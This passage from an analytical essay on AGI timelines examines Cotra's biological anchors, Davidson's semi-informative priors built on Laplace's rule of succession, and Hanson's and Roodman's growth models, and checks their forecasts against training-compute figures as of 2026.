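The lifetime anchor, the simplest, counts the operations a brain performs in its first 32 years. That is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because AI models of the time needed far more experience than people do (GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text) and because babies may be born with knowledge that a model has to learn. She raised the median again, to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford the smallest amounts this anchor allowed and had not produced anything transformative.

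The three network anchors take only the brain's speed from biology and get the rest from machine learning. A network that fast, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of training examples it needs grows almost in proportion to its parameters. The computation is the speed multiplied by the length of an example and the number of examples. If each example lasts 32 seconds, the median of 10³¹ corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples.

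Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for learning a profession. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for the whole gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution selected genomes rather than designing each synapse in the brain. A human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, and a model with that many parameters would need far fewer training examples, even if each example lasted years. Cotra doubted that a model could be this small, partly because a mouse's genome is about as long as ours. If genome length determined the cost of training, she estimated, researchers could already have trained a model to learn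 new video games quickly for about $2.25 million, but nobody had done so despite various attempts.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average population over our evolutionary history was 10²¹ animals with nervous systems like a nematode worm's, each performing 10⁴ operations per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations, towards the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. She was fairly confident that engineers could use less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, less than evolution used in a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals.

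### From computation to a year

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected how much computation developers could afford for the largest training run. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen roughly a million-fold. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

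Cotra's weighted combination of the anchors gave a 10% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to about 2040. Her view of the brain had hardly changed, but she had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, since it would soon produce the remaining advances, and that a model could learn this work from short examples.

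### Does the brain's consumption matter?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects using the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AGI turns computation into intelligence.

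Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build it. A forecaster would need to know how fast that knowledge is growing and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge, but no graph of either exists. Moravec's measurements of the retina, however careful, don't measure either one.

Yudkowsky is also certain that the brain's computation is not the minimum for general intelligence. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of things one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally possible. This is a good argument against treating 10¹⁵ as a threshold AI must reach.

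A month earlier, Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had defended a weaker reading of Cotra's work in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agreed that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra describes. But if that method would work, he argued, the date when someone can afford it is a rough latest date for transformative AI, since any cheaper method would only bring it sooner. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060, when even very large training runs should be affordable, and at two in three by 2100, when matching evolution's entire computation should be affordable too.

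In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky tells Yudkowsky that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks similar conditions hold for computation. He also finds it reasonable to assume that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

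Most of Yudkowsky's objections don't undermine the bounding argument, because a latest date can be correct even if AGI turns out to be nothing like a brain. But the argument does depend on the computation-heavy method working. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something that needed less computation, would be enough. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

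The argument also gives a reason to be surprised by a late arrival but not by an early one, because it doesn't rule out methods that need less computation. Karnofsky nevertheless had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. He had to support that limit with other considerations, such as the time needed to assemble training data, and it now looks like the weakest part of his forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of models based on computation now fall in the 2030s.

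### What the largest training runs have reached

Cotra's forecast of raw computation was very accurate. In her model, the largest training run of 2025 cost $1 billion and got 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ in total. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish such figures, and no firm one exists for the leading models of 2026. If the largest runs have kept growing at the recent rate of about 3.6 times a year, they now use around 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

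AI training had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations by 2022. Training Google's language model PaLM that year took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but PaLM clearly lacked the general abilities of an educated 32-year-old. If a brain does run at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the training methods of 2022 got much less out of each operation than a growing child does.

Cotra's own medians are harder to compare with recent runs because she stated them for 2020 algorithms, and an operation now achieves more. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms, which is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median and about a tenth of the short-horizon network's. Cotra had assumed a factor of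 about 1.3 a year, which would make the same run equivalent to only 10²⁸, barely reaching the lifetime anchor's median.

Alexander blames most of Cotra's error on her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a successor to her model with a median of 2043. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast moved to 2030.

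Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. Alexander finds no sign by 2026 of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected, and AI has kept improving well beyond GPT-4, largely through scale. But since 2024, models have also gained a lot from using more computation while they answer a question, which falls outside Cotra's framework because her totals cover only training. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and that the amount of computation required would depend heavily on what researchers learned.

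Nobody can check how much computation AGI requires until people agree that someone has built it, so Alexander is too generous in thinking that the anchors have held up well. Those who believe the best current models already qualify should conclude that the requirement lay between Cotra's two lowest anchors, to which she gave a combined weight of 25%. Everyone else can conclude only that it is higher than about 10³⁰.

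### One brain, six classes

Cotra could treat the human brain as the product of a 32-year education, of a 750-megabyte genome, or of 600 million years of evolution, much as the insurer in the first section could assign one driver four correct crash rates. A forecaster who measures the brain doesn't need to find many cases, but still has to decide which of these processes training an AI resembles. The resulting estimates range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ floating-point operations, and neuroscience can't determine which one to use.

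Cotra dealt with this by dividing her probability among several estimates, and she acknowledged that her weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, directed his main criticism at this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Some later forecasters have dropped the biological comparison. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model that estimates the required computation from time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete.

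The choice of anchor nevertheless affected Cotra's median less than one might expect. Alexander notes that the low and high anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network would barely change the result. Exponential growth also turns enormous differences in computation into moderate differences in time. If effective computation grows 3.6 times a year, as Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected, it covers the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors in about 23 years. At 10.7 times a year, the rate he gives for recent years, it takes about 13 years. If limits on spending or hardware stop this growth first, a forecaster who favours the lifetime anchor will still expect AGI soon, while one who favours the evolution anchor may have no reason to expect it at all.

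## Ambitious research goals: Davidson's prior from decades of failed attempts

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson wanted a starting point that didn't depend on choosing between biological anchors. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and by the end of 2020 had failed for 64 years. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) treats AGI as one ambitious research goal among many and asks how likely researchers are to reach it, given that record.

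Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the computation they used, and whether anyone has built AGI. This person knows how long ambitious research tends to take but not what existing AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He offers the answer as a prior, which readers should then adjust for everything the messages leave out. His definition of AGI also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work. He chose 2036 because Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10%.

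### From sunrises to AGI

Davidson begins with a puzzle from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, how likely should they think it is to rise tomorrow? Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident for someone who has seen only three sunrises.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of a sunrise, and initially assumed that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. His rule of succession then gives the chance of another sunrise after *N* sunrises in *N* days as (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, so after three real sunrises the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

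For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial has failed. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The same calculation looks less reasonable when it starts in 1956. Before any trials, the rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody who knew how research goes would have accepted those odds. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, since the chance of success in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

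The early optimism also inflates the figure for 2036, because only the failures bring the estimate down. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Someone using Laplace's rule would expect it to last about another month, but anyone who knows how long buildings usually last can make a better estimate.

### Four inputs

Davidson generalises the rule so that a forecaster can use this sort of knowledge. There are four things to choose:

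- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort, before any failure (one half in Laplace's rule);
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast failures lower that chance (one in Laplace's rule, for the imaginary sunrise);
- the start date, before which failures don't count;
- the definition of a trial, which can be a year or a given amount of growth in research or computation.

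If the first-trial probability is 1/*m* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*m* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose the chance of success in the first year of research is 1/100, and a century of research fails. With one virtual success in the prior, the annual chance drops to 1/200. With ten, it drops only to 1/110, which Davidson considers too small a drop because a century of failure is somewhat surprising if the annual chance of success is 1%. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/1,100, which he considers much too large a drop. He prefers using between a half and one virtual success.

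The reference-class problem also affects how many virtual successes to use, a point Davidson credits to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who jointly reviewed his work. A forecaster who can place AGI in one class of similarly difficult projects has reason to use more virtual successes, which keeps the estimate closer to the first-trial probability. A forecaster who is unsure which of several dissimilar classes applies should use fewer, so that the estimate responds faster to evidence.

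With one virtual success, the arithmetic is simple. Let *b* = *m* − 1. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). Multiply *k* of these fractions together and they cancel as before, so the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is

*k*/(*b* + *n* + *k*).

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300, so *b* is 299. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Before any failures, the chance of success within *k* years reaches one half when *k* equals *b*, so choosing 1/300 amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

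The start date matters less than one might expect. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain, which raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. One could argue that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and starting then gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. Because technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, Davidson also tries giving less weight to years with fewer people or slower progress. This reduces the seven millennia before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials and gives about 3%.

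### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the result. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson sets it using four reference classes, some of which support a higher figure and others a lower one.

| Reference class | How Davidson counted | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
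| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in 10,000 years, adjusted for the pace of progress | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The rate at which mathematicians settle open conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

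AGI fits most naturally in the class of ambitious technologies, because well-funded laboratories are openly trying to build it and most experts consider it possible. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists some of this class's successes. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but there was an atomic bomb by 1945. Nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, but people had landed on the moon by 1969. The cautious estimate of 1/300 gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort, and the optimistic estimate of 1/50 gives it a 50% chance within 50 years.

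However, the list leaves out fields that pursued equally ambitious goals and failed, or that are still trying, such as fusion. Davidson acknowledges this selection bias and allows for it in the cautious estimate, but he sets the size of the allowance by judgement. His central figure therefore comes from the class he considers most relevant, even though there is no count of total attempts in that class.

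Davidson counts two transformative technologies in 10,000 years, farming and industry. If every year counted equally, the chance of another would be 1 in 5,000 each year. He instead assumes that a year in which technology improves by 2% is twice as likely to bring a transformation as one in which it improves by 1%. This gives modern years much more weight than ancient ones, and his estimates of the chance in 1957 range from 1 in 130 to 1 in 40. He treats these as upper limits on the chance of AGI, because AGI is only one of the things that might transform society.

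Davidson added the technologies under way in 2020 as a check on the method. Giving a generous probability to every ambitious goal in every field would imply far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects.

Mathematical conjectures have the best data, which the research group AI Impacts collected without choosing the problems for their difficulty. Davidson still gives them the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. None of his reference classes both closely resembles AGI development and has a large sample.

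Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thought it would be hard to defend anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. With calendar years as trials, his range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036. He described all four arguments as fairly weak. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems, the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Davidson did not calculate first-trial probabilities for these. The probability for ancient ambitions would presumably be much lower, although people did eventually reach the moon.

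### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand spent it working on AI. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions.

One is based on the growth of research. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, so Davidson counts each 4% of growth as one trial. He uses percentages because extra research tends to have diminishing returns, and because he was unsure how much effort AGI requires, even to within an order of magnitude. Published AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, or 2.75 trials a year. That makes 176 failures by the end of 2020 and another 44 trials by 2036, and the formula gives 44/519, or 8.5%. Davidson's more exact calculation gives 8%.

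The other definition uses the computation in the largest training run so far. Davidson estimated from research on image recognition that a 1% increase in research was equivalent to about a 5% increase in computation, so a trial becomes a 20% increase in computation. He assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 7% if spending on the largest run reaches $100 million and 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

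He averaged these figures with three models that use biological estimates from Carlsmith and Cotra, and got 15%. Anchoring on evolution's computation gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036 than anchoring on a human lifetime's, even though evolution's is vastly larger. In the evolution model, AGI is impossible with fewer than 10²¹ operations, about what a brain performs in two weeks. Developers had passed that level only recently, so the model has a late start date and counts hardly any failures.

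| Definition of a trial | Low (1/1,000) | Central (1/300) | High (1/100) | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest chance of arriving by 2020, since it hadn't arrived. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure falls to 1% with more pessimistic inputs (no weight on computation and 20% on impossibility) and rises to 18% with more optimistic ones (most of the weight on late start dates). He chose the weights by intuition and expected other people to arrive at different numbers.

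The model helps answer the common argument that AGI can't be near because people have failed to build it for so long. Even someone who started with Laplace's far too optimistic prior would still be at 20% after 64 failures. A forecaster who says 1% is relying on something other than those failures, usually a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, 64 failures lower the annual chance only to 1/1,064, so they barely contribute to the low figure.

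### The calculation at the end of 2026

If AGI counts as not yet built at the end of 2026, 70 calendar-year trials have failed and ten remain until the end of 2036. With one virtual success, the chances of AGI by then are as follows.

| First-trial probability | At the end of 2020 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
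| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the result has fallen from 16/379 to 10/379. The denominator stays the same because each failed year moves from *k*, the years remaining, to *n*, the years of failure. Each one therefore lowers the probability by 1/379, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Nearly all of the fall comes from having less time left. The chance of AGI within the next ten years has barely moved, from 2.68% to 2.64%, because another year of failure is weak evidence when the chance of success each year is only about 1 in 370.

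The median date moves later at a faster rate, by two years for each year without success. After *n* failures, the formula gives an even chance of success within another *b* + *n* years, so each failed year makes that wait a year longer and also starts it a year later. The median was 2383 at the end of 2020 and is now 2395.

Over the same period, forecasters who were following AI, including Cotra and the surveyed AI researchers, moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. They could see what the new systems did, whereas Davidson's isolated person learns only that AGI hasn't arrived and so couldn't distinguish a decade of rapid progress from a decade of none.

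Davidson acknowledged that some people would consider the excluded evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, because the AI of the time was obviously well short of AGI. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Now that AI can do so much more, leaving the evidence out probably makes the figures too low. Davidson's own 2023 model, which draws on the details of AI development, had a median of 2043, while his prior gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI rated the prior the best of the outside-view models it reviewed, but found that such models predicted longer timelines than inside-view ones.

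The estimates based on research and computation don't have to decline as 2036 approaches, because fast growth adds more trials to the years that remain. If research had kept growing at a steady 11%, the research-based estimate would still have fallen from 8.5% to 5.3%. Computation has grown much faster than Davidson cautiously assumed. Under his assumption, the largest run of 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure developers have already passed according to the estimates in the last section.

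By Davidson's definition, the growth of the largest training runs amounted to about 220 trials between 1956 and 2020 and about 48 more by 2026. If the runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, there will be another 70 trials by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2036, which is within the 7% to 13% range he got in 2020, despite the six extra years of failure. Developers may not be able to afford such growth for another decade, and half as many new trials would give about 6%.

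With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar years as trials, the prior gave a 19% chance of success within the first 70 years. If today's strongest models already are AGI, that success would be mildly surprising, but it would not be a reason to reject the prior.

### Whether there was ever a first trial

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the model, called the prior "useless" on the forum LessWrong. The reader objected that it makes no sense to treat a "first trial" of AGI as clear-cut, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials.

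Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957, for instance, because the early researchers had so much to do first. He replies in an appendix that the model doesn't need trials. A forecaster can instead state directly how likely AGI is to arrive in each year, as seen from 1956. With one virtual success, the chance for year *n* is roughly *b*/(*b* + *n*)², which starts at about 1/*b* and falls to a quarter of that by year *b*. Davidson expects other curves to change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided they reflect the same view of how hard AGI looked at the start and how much failure should count.

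Davidson tested this by assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first century at 25%. The 4.2% rises to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring more achievements makes early success almost impossible and leaves more of the 25% for later decades. A model in which the achievements must happen in order gives similar results.

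These models assume that nobody knows how many steps are left, and knowing the number could change the forecast drastically. If three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of happening by 2036, so the chance of getting all three is only 0.8%. Davidson considers full independence too strong an assumption, since it would mean that solving 997 other problems was no reason for more optimism about the last three. Still, the example shows how much the forecast depends on evidence about the state of the field, which he deliberately left out.

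His reply answers the complaint about trials but doesn't make 1/300 any better supported, and the whole forecast now depends on the claim that AGI had an even chance of taking 299 years. The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with those that make readers search for them. The most important assumption here is a single number, and Davidson provides an online tool that lets readers replace it with their own.

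### Other objections

Davidson also asks whether the method would have given much the same forecast for a grandmaster-level chess program or a superintelligence. It needn't have, because a forecaster could choose different reference classes and a different first-trial probability for each. But he concedes that such rough judgements may not reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. This is a serious limitation, because other AGI forecasts vary so much with the definition.

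A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raises the observation selection effect again, suggesting that one treat oneself as a random member of the group of people who wonder when AGI will arrive. If that group grows exponentially until AGI is built, about half of its members will live during the last doubling, so someone asking now should expect AGI fairly soon. This argument would shift the prior towards the present, but like the arguments about evolution, it depends on which observers one counts.

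Joe Halpern, a computer scientist and another reviewer, called Davidson's work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people would think of more relevant factors. He also thought that a breakthrough should change the chance of success in later trials, and that Davidson had given this too little attention.

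Halpern mainly objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both say 50%. Davidson's final step, averaging many priors into 8%, hides this kind of difference in knowledge. Halpern would keep all the priors, adjust their weights as evidence comes in, and choose the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action.

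In his reply, Davidson gave an example where this would change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted priors imply that AGI is far off, and one implies that it is near. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value won't invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who minimises their largest possible regret will invest. Davidson agreed that merging the priors suits only people who maximise expected value. He said he had begun with the simplest version, and that comparing decision rules would have meant working out the value of each possible action for each possible arrival date.

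## Past economic and technological transitions: rival classes, opposite forecasts

Writers on AI draw on the same past but group its events differently. Davidson counted farming and industry as two transformations in 10,000 years and used them to limit the estimated chance of a third. Two decades earlier, Robin Hanson had used the same two events to forecast an economy that doubles in size every few weeks. Other writers compare AI to steam, electricity and computers, and expect it to change the economy gradually over several decades. One critic compared people who expect AI to transform everything with the many believers who have wrongly awaited a new world.

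### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson describes the last two million years as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which world output (the total value of everything people produce) doubled at regular intervals. He adds an earlier mode in which the largest animal brains doubled in size at regular intervals, because a human economy could begin only after a land animal with hands had evolved a large enough brain.

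| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The last row looks odd because Hanson's model treats the change from farming to industry as very gradual and still under way in 2000. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and in the model the doubling time eventually falls to 6.3 years.

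To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will outpace industry by about as much as each earlier mode outpaced the one before. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode will begin, he assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Hunting lasted for about nine and farming for between seven and eight. Industry had already passed nine by 2000, so on this assumption the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120, and Hanson concludes that a transition is likely within a century.

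This calculation doesn't involve AI, and Hanson makes that connection separately in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of the American economy, so even a revolution in manufacturing would have a limited effect. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace human workers would affect almost everything. Companies could also make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. This argument is about how economies work, and someone could accept it without believing in growth modes.

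The three speed-ups are similar only in Hanson's preferred version of the model, so the forecast of about two weeks is less precise than it looks. He also tried adding the modes together, which required an extra mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. This version fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but its speed-ups vary so much that the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

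So few cases can support only weak conclusions. A standard statistical calculation assumes that the next speed-up is a random draw from the same bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) as the earlier ones. With the three speed-ups of the preferred version, the 95% range for the next doubling time is about half a week to seven weeks. With the four speed-ups of the simpler version, the range is three hours to more than 450 years, so growth might slow down.

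The oldest cases also rest on very little data, since Hanson has only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. By his figures, hunters increased from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. That is 8.6 doublings, or an average of one every 230,000 years, but the average would be the same if the population had grown in a few bursts and stagnated in between.

Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. The simple version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the industrial transition in 2060. He concluded that the model was better at predicting growth rates than dates, which limits its use for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

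A harder test is to forecast industry from the earlier modes alone. Someone in 1700 who had Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming would have predicted a doubling time of four to six years, close to the actual figure. But if they had expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting, they would have dated the transition to around 3200.

The forecast itself will take a long time to test. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restates it as a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster. One reader objected that if it came true in 2130, few people would remember the prediction, mainly because most who knew of it would have died.

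### A curve that reaches infinity

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits the same sort of history with one accelerating curve instead of separate modes. In Roodman's model, doublings get faster as the economy gets larger, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. A common explanation is that a larger population has more ideas, which raise output, and for most of history higher output allowed the population to grow further.

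If the next doubling of output takes 15 years and each later one takes two thirds as long as the last, the doublings take 15, 10, 6.7, 4.4 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 45 years. Roodman's curve likewise reaches infinite output in finite time, even with random shocks added to the model. His median date is 2047. Output can't become infinite, so the model must leave out something that would eventually stop the growth, such as limited natural resources. The forecast is therefore that growth will speed up enormously unless something intervenes.

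Earlier curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population is about eight billion, and its growth has slowed. A similar curve that Hanson fitted to his data on output reached infinity in 2004.

Growth has also stopped accelerating. According to Roodman's Open Philanthropy article, the world economy doubled in the 19 years between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than the 15-year doubling in Hanson's description of the industrial era. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. Richer people tend to have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to a larger population and more ideas. AI that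 could do the work of researchers might restore that link. But then AGI would cause the renewed acceleration, and a forecaster who uses the old trend to predict AGI has to assume that something will bring the trend back.

In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman says the historical data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". For example, a 50% error in the estimated population for AD 1 could change whether growth appears to have been faster in the following 1,500 years than before. Hanson and Roodman both rely heavily on such estimates, because their output figures for most of history are really population figures.

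### Technologies that took decades

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of an economy, as steam power, electricity and computers did. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, traces the spread of electricity. Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged factories to suit the work. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

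In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with large economic effects taking decades. AI methods may improve quickly, but people and organisations change how they work much more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

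Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals, including doctors, had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. They also argued that AI could speed up research on AI itself, which would make electricity a poor guide. Later that year, members of both camps agreed in an article in the magazine *Asterisk* that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. By strong AGI they meant a system that actually matches people in every area.

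That is a sensible compromise, but it means the history of electricity can't show when AGI will arrive, because both sides apply that history only to the period before AGI arrives. The history does show that a technology can exist for decades before it has much effect on output, since Edison's power stations were already working in 1882. The same could be true of an early AGI that was expensive or that people did not trust.

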